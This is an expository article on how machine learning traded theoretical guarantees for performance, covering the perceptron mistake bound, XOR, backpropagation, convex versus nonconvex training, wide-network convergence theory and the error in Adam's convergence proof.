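# How machine learning gave up theoretical guarantees for better performance, and the attempts to regain assurance

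## What a guarantee in machine learning says

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Since about 1960, researchers have proved theorems about some of its methods, for example that a training procedure will find the best available solution, or that a trained program's error rate on new data will not exceed a stated limit. Several times since then, researchers have replaced methods that had such theorems with methods that worked better but had none. Today's chatbots and image recognizers are results of those choices. Anyone who has to vouch for such a system needs to know what the old theorems guaranteed and which of those guarantees were lost.

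### The basic terms

A *model* is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". It contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which are set by training. Supervised learning trains the model on examples, each an input paired with the right output. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model is on those examples, and training tries to reduce it. The usual method is *gradient descent*, which computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

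A *neural network* is a model made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The units between the input and the output are *hidden units*.

*Training error* is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. *Test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training, and it estimates the model's error on new data. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, points out that theorems about the gap need an assumption about where the data came from, while theorems about making the training error small tend not to. The standard assumption, called the *i.i.d.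 assumption*, is that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even a poll of voters satisfies it only roughly, since some people never answer and populations change.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards rather than correct answers. Training adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it collects more reward over time.

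### Conditions and a conclusion

A *guarantee* is a theorem with two parts. The conditions describe the data, the model or the training procedure. The conclusion is a property that the method or model has whenever the conditions hold. If the conditions fail, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't show whether the method or model has the property.

*Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, a 2015 essay by Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, for the data-science website KDnuggets, describes what researchers would like to prove about a learning algorithm. Ideally, they would prove that it finds a model no worse than the best in some class. Failing that, they would want a limit on how much worse the model can be, or at least a proof that it comes close to the best with high probability after a fixed running time.

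A guarantee is different from evidence and from an explanation. A classifier that labels 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly has good evidence behind it but no theorem, and how well that result predicts its accuracy on later images depends on how closely they resemble the test images. Someone can check a proof line by line and still have little idea why the method does well on photographs, or have a good explanation that nobody has turned into a proof. *Assurance* is a broader term than any of these, and means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, whether that confidence rests on proof, testing or both.

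Guarantees also differ in strength. A worst-case claim covers every input that meets the conditions, including inputs that an adversary picks. An average-case claim covers typical inputs, under some definition of typical. A finite-time claim holds after a stated number of steps or examples, while an asymptotic claim holds eventually, without specifying how many are needed.

### The perceptron convergence theorem

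The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is one of the simplest learning machines. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Mathematicians could prove only a narrower claim about it, which is a good example of a guarantee because the whole proof fits in a few lines.

The perceptron sorts inputs into two classes. Each input x is a list of numbers with a correct label y, which is +1 or −1. The perceptron has a matching list of weights w, which start at zero. It computes the dot product w·x by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, then outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The weights change only after a mistake, when the learning rule replaces w with w + yx, which tilts the boundary between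 the classes towards getting that example right.

Suppose every input has length at most R, and some line through the origin separates the two classes with margin g, meaning that every input is on the correct side of the line and at least g away from it. (With three numbers per input, the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a "hyperplane".) Then the perceptron makes at most (R/g)² mistakes, however long it runs.

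For the proof, let u be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the separating line and points to the positive side. The margin condition is then y(u·x) ≥ g for every example.

1. Each mistake adds yx to the weights, and so raises u·w by at least g. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mg.
2. The squared length of the new weights is ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, precisely because the perceptron got this example wrong. So each mistake adds at most R² to the squared length, and after M mistakes the length of w is at most R√M.
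3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w. Hence Mg ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/g)².

With R = 1 and g = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes. After a 101st, the weights would have to extend at least 10.1 in the direction u but have a total length of at most 10.05, which is impossible.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave essentially this argument for a theorem that was, by his account, already one of the most often re-proved in the field. He concluded that, if a solution exists, the corrections stop after some finite number from any starting weights. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, and most textbooks now attach his name to a version that gives an explicit bound on that number. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, which became the standard critique of these machines, called it "vacuous" to cite the convergence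 theorem as assurance that learning will eventually succeed, because a real device has finitely many settings and could also succeed eventually by trying them all. They wanted to know how much faster than that the perceptron learns, which a proof of finiteness alone does not show.

The (R/g)² form partly answers them. It holds in the worst case, so even an adversary who chose the examples and their order, within the conditions, could not force a 101st mistake. It limits how many mistakes occur but not when, so a rare kind of input could cause the hundredth after a million rounds. But on a fixed training set that the perceptron goes through repeatedly, at most 100 passes can contain a mistake, so by the 101st it has every example right.

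The bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs (how many numbers each contains), and theorists still use this fact. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) uses the theorem as a lemma, and its main result relies on the bound being independent of dimension. However, the margin can shrink as the dimension grows. In *The Perceptron Algorithm*, Sundgot and Gulliksen constructed separable sets for which the number of corrections must grow faster than exponentially with dimension. For inputs of 32 numbers, each +1 or −1, their formula gives a set of 32 examples on which the perceptron needs at least 8¹⁶ corrections, about 281 trillion. This is consistent with the theorem, since the margin is under a millionth, which makes (R/g)² enormous.

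The guarantee so far covers only examples the perceptron has trained on. Extending it to new examples also requires the i.i.d. assumption. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* presents an argument by the Soviet statisticians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis that does this for a slightly stricter perceptron, which also corrects itself when an answer is right but too close to the boundary. This perceptron makes at most (2 + R²)/g² corrections, or 300 with the numbers above. If it trains on n examples until no corrections remain, its chance of error on a new example, averaged over random draws of the data, is at most 300/(n + 1). That limit is 1% with 29,999 examples but 300% with 99. A limit of 300% is a *vacuous bound*, meaning it is true but too weak to be informative.

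### XOR, where the condition fails

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This puts (0,1) and (1,0) in one class and (0,0) and (1,1) in the other. Plotted on a plane, the four points form the corners of a square, with each class occupying a diagonally opposite pair.

No line separates them, even one that misses the origin. Such a line would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b with

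- b < 0, for (0,0)
- w₁ + b > 0, for (1,0)
- w₂ + b > 0, for (0,1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for (1,1).

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both be true, so the best any line can do is classify three of the four points correctly, an error of 1/4. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) note this in their survey of such limits, *The Mathematics of AI Winters*.

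We can still run the perceptron on this, with a constant 1 appended to each input so that b can be learned like any other weight. The algorithm starts with weights (0, 0, 0) and processes (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in turn. It makes a mistake on each, and the weights go to (0, 0, −1), then (0, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1), then back to (0, 0, 0), so every later pass repeats the first. Sundgot and Gulliksen show more generally that when no line can separate the data, the weights stay within a fixed distance of the origin but the algorithm never stops.

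Weaker theorems hold even for data that no line separates. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that the perceptron makes at most (R/g + √L)² mistakes on any data, where L adds up how far some chosen line falls short of the margin on the examples the perceptron got wrong. If a few points are mislabelled, L is small and the bound is still useful. On XOR, L grows with every pass through the data, so the bound keeps growing too.

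### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

The perceptron is a toy by present standards, but the questions it raises apply to every theorem of this kind.

1. *Do its conditions hold in practice?* For the perceptron, usually not: Mohri and Rostamizadeh remark that real training data is typically not separable. Lipton's essay for KDnuggets has a case from text analysis, where proofs about a popular topic-finding model assume that a document's words are picked without regard to their neighbours. No real document is like that, and the model is useful all the same.
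2. *Is the bound tight enough to matter?* A limit of 100 mistakes is worth having and a limit of 281 trillion is not. A worst-case bound may also be far from what happens on ordinary data, in which case the method with the better bound need not be the better method.
3. *Is the proved property the one we care about?* The theorem counts mistakes on the examples presented. It does not cover new data without a further assumption, and it weighs a missed tumour the same as a false alarm.
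4. *What does keeping it cost?* Here the price is to stay with straight lines. Lipton compares a spell-checker, which will catch certain errors every time, with a human editor, who may fall asleep or ignore the email but can do far more for a document. One can always strengthen a guarantee by making the class of models poorer.

That last price is what the field declined to pay in the 1980s.

### From the perceptron to backpropagation

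There were two ways to solve XOR. One was to give the perceptron a better description of the input. With a third number that is 1 when the first two are both 1, and 0 otherwise, a linear rule suffices and the theorem applies again, but a person has to think of that number. The other was to add hidden units, so that the network could learn a better description itself.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed that a network can compute XOR with one hidden unit. The unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to the output unit, cancelling the +1 that arrives from each input. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can represent any mapping, but the weights still had to be learned. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the perceptron had a simple "guaranteed learning rule" for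 problems solvable without hidden units, and that no equally powerful rule existed for problems that need them.

*Backpropagation* computes the gradient of the loss for a network with any number of layers. It became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold has no useful slope, so each unit uses a smooth S-shaped function instead. A forward pass computes the network's output. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Gradient descent uses the resulting gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss.

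The gradient is exact, but there was no longer any proof that following it leads to a good solution. For a network of linear units with no hidden layer, the squared-error loss is *convex*, shaped like a bowl, and small enough steps downhill reach the bottom. Hidden units can create separate valleys in the surface, and the 1986 paper acknowledges that gradient descent "is not guaranteed to find a global minimum." Probably no efficient training method can guarantee success in every case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1992 that deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among problems that computer scientists believe no algorithm solves quickly in every case. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress, that is a worst-case result, and the networks people train in practice may be much easier.

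The case for backpropagation was experimental. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and hit a bad local minimum twice. Both times, the network gave the right output for two of the four inputs and stayed at 0.5 for the other two, however much longer it trained. In 1986 they reported that such minima were very rare across many tasks and had appeared only in networks with barely enough connections to solve the problem. Their explanation, which was fruitful but unproved, was that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and these dimensions provide paths around the barriers that create such minima.

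Losing the guarantee hardly matters for XOR, because one can check the network on all four possible inputs. Photographs and speech have far too many possible inputs to check, so people have to judge from evidence how a trained network will behave on the ones they haven't tested.

The later episodes overlap in time:

- 1992–2015: Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method with a convergence proof for tables, moves to deep neural networks.
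- 1995–2012: support vector machines, with convex training and error bounds, flourish and then give way to deep networks in image recognition.
- 2014–2018: the optimizer Adam becomes a standard tool, and researchers then find an error in its convergence proof.
- 2015–2024: methods for training policies pass from TRPO, with its theory of improvement at every update, to PPO and GRPO.
- 2016–2017: experiments on random labels expose how little the standard generalization bounds explain about deep networks.

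## From convex to nonconvex training

Adding hidden units made the training problem nonconvex. Nearly every proof that gradient descent reaches the best solution depends on convexity or on some property that can substitute for it.

### What convexity guarantees

A loss f is *convex* if, for any two settings of the weights x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y).

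In a picture, a straight line between two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface.

On a convex loss surface, every local minimum is a global one. Suppose x is a local minimum, so that no point within some small distance of it has a lower loss, and suppose that a point z further away does. Because the loss f is convex, its value a fraction t of the way from x to z is at most (1 − t)·f(x) + t·f(z), which is less than f(x) for every t above zero. But for a small enough t, this point is still within that small distance of x, where no lower loss exists, so there can be no such z.

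Convexity also tells us how long gradient descent takes. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove the standard bound for a convex loss that is also *smooth*, meaning that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld, for some constant L. With steps of size 1/L, the loss after k steps satisfies

f(x_k) − f* ≤ L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k),

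where x₀ is the starting point, x* is a minimizer and f* is the lowest loss. If L = 1 and the start is a distance of 10 from the minimizer, 500 steps bring the loss to within 0.1 of the lowest value, and 5,000 steps to within 0.01. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The proof tracks the quantity (L/2)‖x_k − x*‖² + k(f(x_k) − f*), which never increases. It starts at (L/2)‖x₀ − x*‖², so its second part can never exceed that, and dividing by k gives the result.

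If the bowl also curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction (*strong convexity*), it has exactly one minimizer, and each step multiplies the squared distance to that minimizer by at most 1 − μ/L. With μ = 0.01 in the example above, 500 steps shrink the squared distance from 100 to less than 0.7.

If the loss is smooth but not convex, each step of size 1/L still lowers it by at least ‖gradient‖²/(2L). The total drop cannot exceed f(x₀) − f*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest loss, so at least one of the first k steps must start from a point where the squared gradient is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/k. If that gap is 50, L = 1 and k = 500, the gradient at that point has length at most about 0.45. This conclusion is much weaker than the one for convex losses because it doesn't limit how much loss remains. Gradient descent gets near a *stationary point*, where the gradient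 is zero, but that point may be a poor local minimum or a *saddle*, from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for reaching a global minimum. The function t² + 3 sin² t is not convex, yet its only stationary point is its global minimum. It satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss. Wherever the gradient is small, the loss must therefore be close to its minimum. Much of the later theory of neural networks is a search for circumstances in which a similar condition holds.

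### The smallest nonconvex network

In his 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, Yann LeCun used the smallest network with a hidden layer to illustrate the problem. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and must learn to map 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5.

If the network computes w₂·tanh(w₁x), its loss is not convex. The S-shaped function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of both weights leaves the output unchanged. The weights (1, 1.082) fit both examples almost exactly, and therefore so do (−1, −1.082). Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for every input and has a squared error of 0.25 on each example. If the loss were convex, its value at this midpoint could be no higher than the average of its values at the other two points, which is almost zero.

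The point (0, 0) is also a saddle. The error falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) never leaves.

Nonconvexity of this kind is mostly harmless, because the mirror-image solutions compute the same function. Larger networks have far more of these solutions. With ten such hidden units, flipping the signs of any unit's weights and reordering the units gives about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. LeCun thought that many of the local minima in large networks are equivalent in this way, and that it doesn't matter which one training reaches.

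### What the hardness results rule out

There could still be bad local minima, and the result in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) makes it unlikely that any efficient method avoids them all in the worst case. Training is already hard with two hidden units, whereas for a single threshold unit, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any weights reproduce all the labels.

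Even when the worst case arises, the result does not rule out training a useful network. A network that gets 99% of the labels right may be good enough. A bigger network may also remove the difficulty, since a single hidden layer with one threshold unit per example can fit any consistent set of labels. Blum and Rivest concluded that it is important to find a suitable network and input encoding, and they left open the case of smooth units.

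Later work has extended the result but has not changed the overall conclusion much. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists hardness proofs for networks of *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and for inputs of a fixed dimension. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that exact training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists believe this problem is harder than the NP-complete problems. But the proof relies on an architecture chosen to be difficult, and it concerns finding the exact optimum, which few practitioners want.

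### LeCun's comparison of 2007

By 2007 many researchers considered convexity an advantage in a model. The leading method was the *support vector machine* (SVM), which had both convex training and error bounds. A typical SVM keeps some of the training images as templates, measures how similar a new image is to each, and learns a weight for each similarity. LeCun compared it with a *convolutional network*, which passes small filters over the image, pools their responses over neighbouring positions, and repeats this in several layers. Backpropagation trains all the layers together, and the loss is highly nonconvex.

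The images showed 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Two cameras side by side photographed each toy from 162 angles under six kinds of lighting. The researchers used half the toys for training and half for testing, with 24,300 image pairs in each set. In a harder version, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the toys, set them against cluttered backgrounds with other objects near the edges, and added a sixth category of images with no toy in the middle. This version had 291,600 training pairs.

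| Method | Error, uniform background | Error, cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on raw pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| SVM on the network's learned features | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The first two rows and the last figure are from LeCun's slides. The remaining figure is from Bengio and LeCun (2007). *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* reports slightly different errors for the network, 6.0–6.2% and 7.2%. The convex problem also took longer to solve on the cluttered images. In the paper's timings, scaled to a single 1 GHz processor, the SVM took 10,944 minutes to train and the network took 5,880. The network's error had fallen to 16.4% after one pass through the data, which took 420 minutes.

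LeCun said of the cluttered result that "the convex loss, VC bounds and representers theorems don't seem to help". But the bottom row of the table complicates the case against convexity. The researchers trained the convolutional network, removed its last layer and trained an SVM on the output of the remaining layers. This SVM was just as convex as the one trained on raw pixels, but its error on the cluttered images was 5.9%, the lowest of all, compared with 43.3% for the raw-pixel SVM. Only the input had changed, so the features were the obstacle. Bengio and LeCun give much the same diagnosis: most of the pixels in a cluttered image belong to the background, so an SVM that compares whole images mostly compares their backgrounds.

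Their results on handwritten digits support the same conclusion. The digits are centred and uniform in size, which suits template matching, and the SVM had an error rate of 1.4%. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 800 units, whose training is also nonconvex, had 1.6%. Convolutional networks had between 0.6% and 0.8%. The improvement came with an architecture suited to images, since nonconvex training alone did not lower the error.

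Convexity mattered indirectly, because the features that improved the SVM's performance came from nonconvex training. The SVM's convex training could adjust only the weights on the similarities, not the representation of the image. The experiment doesn't show whether good features have to be learned this way. A fairer test would also have given the SVM fixed features with a convolutional layout, either designed by hand or made from random filters. Bengio and LeCun deliberately excluded hand-designed features because designing them takes human labour. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that convex methods cannot work.

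### Why training seldom got stuck

Networks were evidently reaching good solutions that no theorem guaranteed they would reach. One explanation was that bad local minima hardly exist in high dimensions. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, argued that the real obstacles are saddle points. For a stationary point to be a local minimum, the surface must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of curving upwards, the chance that all of them did would be about one in a thousand with 10 directions and one in 10³⁰ with 100. The directions are not independent, but physicists had found a similar pattern in random functions, where stationary points with a high loss are almost all saddle points and the local minima have losses close to that of the global minimum.

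Gradient descent moves away from saddles, but it can be very slow. Along a direction with a downward curvature of 0.001, each step of size 0.1 increases the distance from the saddle by one part in 10,000, so doubling it takes nearly 7,000 steps. To someone watching the loss, this looks just like being stuck in a local minimum. The weak point of this account is its analogy with random functions, because a network's loss is not one. Pascanu and colleagues supported the analogy with studies of small and simplified networks, which are evidence that it applies to networks but not proof.

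*Deep linear networks*, whose units apply no S-shaped function or threshold, have a nonconvex loss but provably no bad local minima, meaning none worse than the global minimum. The simplest example has two weights in a row and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². Its gradient is zero only where w₁w₂ = 1, which is the global minimum, and at (0, 0), which is a saddle. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer of linear units have no bad local minima. In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi extended this to any depth, and Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma proved a similar result for linear networks with shortcut connections between layers. Depth does make the saddles worse. With three weights, the loss (1 − w₁w₂w₃)² has no curvature at the origin, so the second derivatives cannot be used to find a direction that reduces the loss. A larger limitation is that a linear network computes a linear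 function however many layers it has, so adding layers does not enable it to learn even XOR.

### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Between 2018 and 2019 several groups proved that gradient descent drives the training loss of real, nonlinear networks to zero, provided the networks are wide enough. Let u be the list of a network's outputs on its n training examples and y the list of correct outputs, and take ½‖u − y‖² as the loss. With very small steps, the outputs change at the rate

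du/dt = −K(u − y).

Here K, the *neural tangent kernel*, is an n × n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on i and on j with respect to the weights. This entry measures how much correcting the output on one example also changes the output on the other.

If K stayed fixed and its smallest eigenvalue λ were above zero, the error ‖u − y‖ would shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, it would fall by a factor of at least about 22,000 by time 100. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights do. But Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that K stays constant in the limit of infinite width, a result that *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) summarizes. A very wide network's output is the sum of many small contributions, so each weight has to move only slightly to correct the output,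 and the gradients hardly change. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition then holds throughout training, so training converges even though the loss is not convex. Other groups proved versions of this result for networks of large but finite width.

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, notes that the width the proofs require is typically a high-order polynomial in the number of examples. Even squaring that number would mean 3.6 billion units per layer for the 60,000 handwritten digits above. The proofs also tend to need very small steps.

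More seriously, the proofs depend on the weights staying near their starting values, a regime that theorists call *lazy training*. The network then behaves like a linear model on features fixed by its random starting weights, and training such a model is a convex problem. The theorem therefore recovers the guarantee by giving up feature learning, which was the reason for accepting nonconvexity. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) cites studies that found lazy networks perform worse than networks whose features change. Mean-field theory, a different infinite-width analysis, lets features change, but its global convergence results are mainly for two-layer networks.

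### Theorems since 2024

Some of the newer theorems are negative results about *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and related methods such as Adam. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved that in ReLU networks the probability that these methods miss the global minimum tends to 1 as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

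The cause is dead units, which output zero for every possible input. A ReLU unit is dead if its weighted sum is negative for all those inputs. Its gradient is then zero too, so training never revives it. For example, suppose a unit has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes max(0, wx + b), where w and b start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The unit is dead from the start if b and w + b are both negative, which happens with probability 3/8. In a layer of 20 such units, at least three are dead 99.3% of the time. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen show that the lowest loss a network can reach with three dead units in its first layer is strictly higher than the lowest it could reach if all the units in that layer worked.

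This is consistent with the results for very wide networks, which assume a network big enough to fit every example perfectly. The negative theorem assumes that the lowest possible loss stays above zero, so the amount of data must grow with the network. It also holds the number of inputs fixed while the layer widens. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, a unit that starts in the same way has less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of being dead on every possible input, and no layer that anyone could build would be wide enough for the argument to apply. The theorem also doesn't establish how far above the lowest loss training ends up. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that SGD may still succeed by reaching a loss slightly above the lowest one, in which case a convergence proof would have to show that instead.

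Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved a related result for the expected loss on new data. For any fully connected network whose units have a flat stretch in their response, as ReLU units do, training has a positive probability of never approaching the best achievable loss. They acknowledge that this is a weak conclusion because the probability could be tiny, although it tends to 1 in very deep networks.

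In 2026, Mu and Klabjan proved the weaker guarantee, that gradient descent converges to a stationary point, for networks of ordinary size. The standard proof needs a limit L on how fast the gradient changes, but network losses have no such limit. For the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the curvature in the w₁ direction is 2w₂², which grows without limit as w₂ does. Mu and Klabjan instead bounded the change in the gradient by a polynomial in the size of the weights. Their result holds for a feedforward network of any width and depth, from any starting point and on any data, as long as the units are smooth (which excludes ReLU) and the steps shrink suitably when the weights grow. The bound on the squared gradient after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/D), where D is the number of layers. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps with two layers and 1,024 times as many with ten. Deeper networks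 did converge more slowly in their experiments on small colour photographs, so the dependence on depth may be real and not just a weakness of the proof. The stationary point may also lie at infinity, in which case the weights grow for ever.

Wang's theorem is broader. It covers many architectures, including a form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. From almost every starting point, gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, and outside a set of measure zero, every stationary point is a global minimum. But the theorem requires even wider layers. By Mu and Klabjan's reading, a layer must have more units than the number of training examples times the number of inputs, which they call "highly unrealistic". Their own experiments used 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, which would require over 150 million units.

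Another option is to change the training method. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) proves convergence to a global minimum for a procedure that updates the weights in blocks. The result holds for any number of hidden layers and doesn't rely on extreme width, but it doesn't cover networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

### What the loss means for assurance

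When a loss is strongly convex, the loss and the data determine the model. Two teams that minimize it properly get the same weights, whatever software or starting point they use, and an auditor can work out properties of the result before training. If a convex problem has several minimizers, adding a small penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the minimizer unique.

For a network, that inference can fail even when training goes perfectly. The tiny network from LeCun's talk fits its two examples with essentially zero loss using either the weights (1, 1.082) or (4, 0.519). For an input of 2, the first pair outputs about 1.04 and the second about 0.52. The training objective doesn't favour either pair, so the starting weights and the step size determine which function training produces. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights would favour one pair here, but in larger networks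 the penalised loss can still have separate minima.

LeCun reported that backpropagation gives very consistent results with large networks. That may be enough for error rates on a test set, but not for vouching for behaviour the test set doesn't cover. Even if the minimizer of the loss doesn't show a behaviour that was penalized in training, training may not have found that minimizer. Evidence that the behaviour is absent therefore has to come from the trained weights, and a team that retrains the network with a new random seed has to collect it again.

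## Adam, an optimizer whose convergence proof was wrong

Even after the field accepted nonconvex losses, researchers could still prove that an optimizer works on convex problems and treat that as a minimum standard. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced what is now the default optimizer for neural networks, along with a false convergence theorem for convex problems that made it seem to meet this standard.

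### How Adam updates the weights

SGD multiplies every weight's gradient by the same step size, which works badly if some weights have gradients a thousand times larger than others. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to scale that weight's step. If g is the gradient for a weight x on the current batch, the update has three parts:

1. m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, a running average of the gradient.
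2. v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², a running average of the squared gradient.
3. x becomes x − αm/√v, where α is the step size.

The memory parameters β₁ and β₂, each at least 0 and less than 1, set how quickly old gradients lose influence. Kingma and Ba recommended α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. A gradient's contribution to v halves about every 693 steps with β₂ = 0.999, and about every 14 steps with β₂ = 0.95. Adam also adds a tiny constant ε to √v to avoid dividing by zero, and corrects both averages for starting at zero.

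Dividing m by √v cancels the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were 1,000 times larger, m and √v would both be 1,000 times larger and the step would stay the same. On the first update, the corrected m equals g and the corrected √v equals the size of g, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly α.

An earlier method, AdaGrad, also gave each weight its own step size, but it divided by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never falls, so the step sizes only shrink, and on neural networks they often shrank too fast. Adam uses a running average in which old gradients fade, so its step sizes can grow again. This made Adam practical, but it also made the convergence proof fail.

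### Regret and the claim of 2015

The theorem, in the version that Kingma and Ba presented at a 2015 conference, concerns *regret*. In each round t, the optimizer picks weights x_t and then receives a convex loss f_t, such as the loss on the next batch. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x),

which is how much more loss it has accumulated than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the average regret R_T/T tends to zero, the optimizer eventually does as well per round as that fixed choice.

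Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret over T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds would cut the bound to a tenth. They assumed that the gradients and the distance between any two parameter vectors Adam produces stay bounded, that the step size shrinks as α/√t, and that β₁ decays towards zero. They acknowledged that the analysis does not apply to nonconvex problems, and for neural networks they relied on experiments, in which Adam often beat other methods.

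Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which they first presented in 2018, found the mistake. The proof bounds the regret partly by a sum of terms of the form

(x_t − x*)² · (√v_t/α_t − √v_{t−1}/α_{t−1}),

where x* is the best fixed choice. If the second factor is never negative, one can replace every squared distance by its largest possible value. The remaining factors then cancel in sequence, leaving a total that grows only as √T. For gradient descent and AdaGrad this is legitimate. But in Adam, v can fall quickly after a large gradient, which makes the factor negative and the replacement invalid.

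By then, other work had relied on the result. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016), for example, restates it as "Theorem 1 (Adam has no-regret)". The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) still gives Adam a regret bound of order √T, despite the refutation.

### A counterexample by hand

Reddi and colleagues also gave convex problems on which Adam fails, which showed that the proof's conclusion was false as well as its reasoning. The simplest kind has one variable, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss in each round is a slope times x, and the slopes repeat in the cycle 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ is a small positive number. The losses over one cycle add up to δx, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

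In the extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0, m is just g and √v is the size of g, so every step has length α and only the sign of the slope matters. In each cycle, the positive slope moves x one step left and the two negative slopes move it two steps right. If α = 0.1 and x starts at the best point, −1, it reaches the worst point, 1, at the end of the 19th cycle. After that it moves to 0.9 and back once per cycle. If the steps shrink over time, as the theory requires, x converges to 1.

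The total loss over a cycle is δ at x = 1 and −δ at x = −1. The regret therefore grows by 2δ every three rounds, and the average regret tends to 2δ/3. With δ = 0.3, that is 0.2 per round, however long Adam runs. The only slope that pushes x in the right direction is more than twice as large as the others, but Adam divides it by its own size, so it counts for no more than one of them.

Longer memories weaken this effect but don't remove it. The average v is always largest in the round when the big slope arrives, so Adam divides the leftward push by more than the rightward ones. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proves this for every β₁ and β₂. At δ = 0, the three values of m in a cycle eventually add up to zero. The first is positive and the other two are negative, and the first has the largest divisor, so x drifts right. It still drifts right if δ is small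 enough. Adam also fails if the slopes come in random order, with probability 1/3 for 2 + δ and 2/3 for −1.

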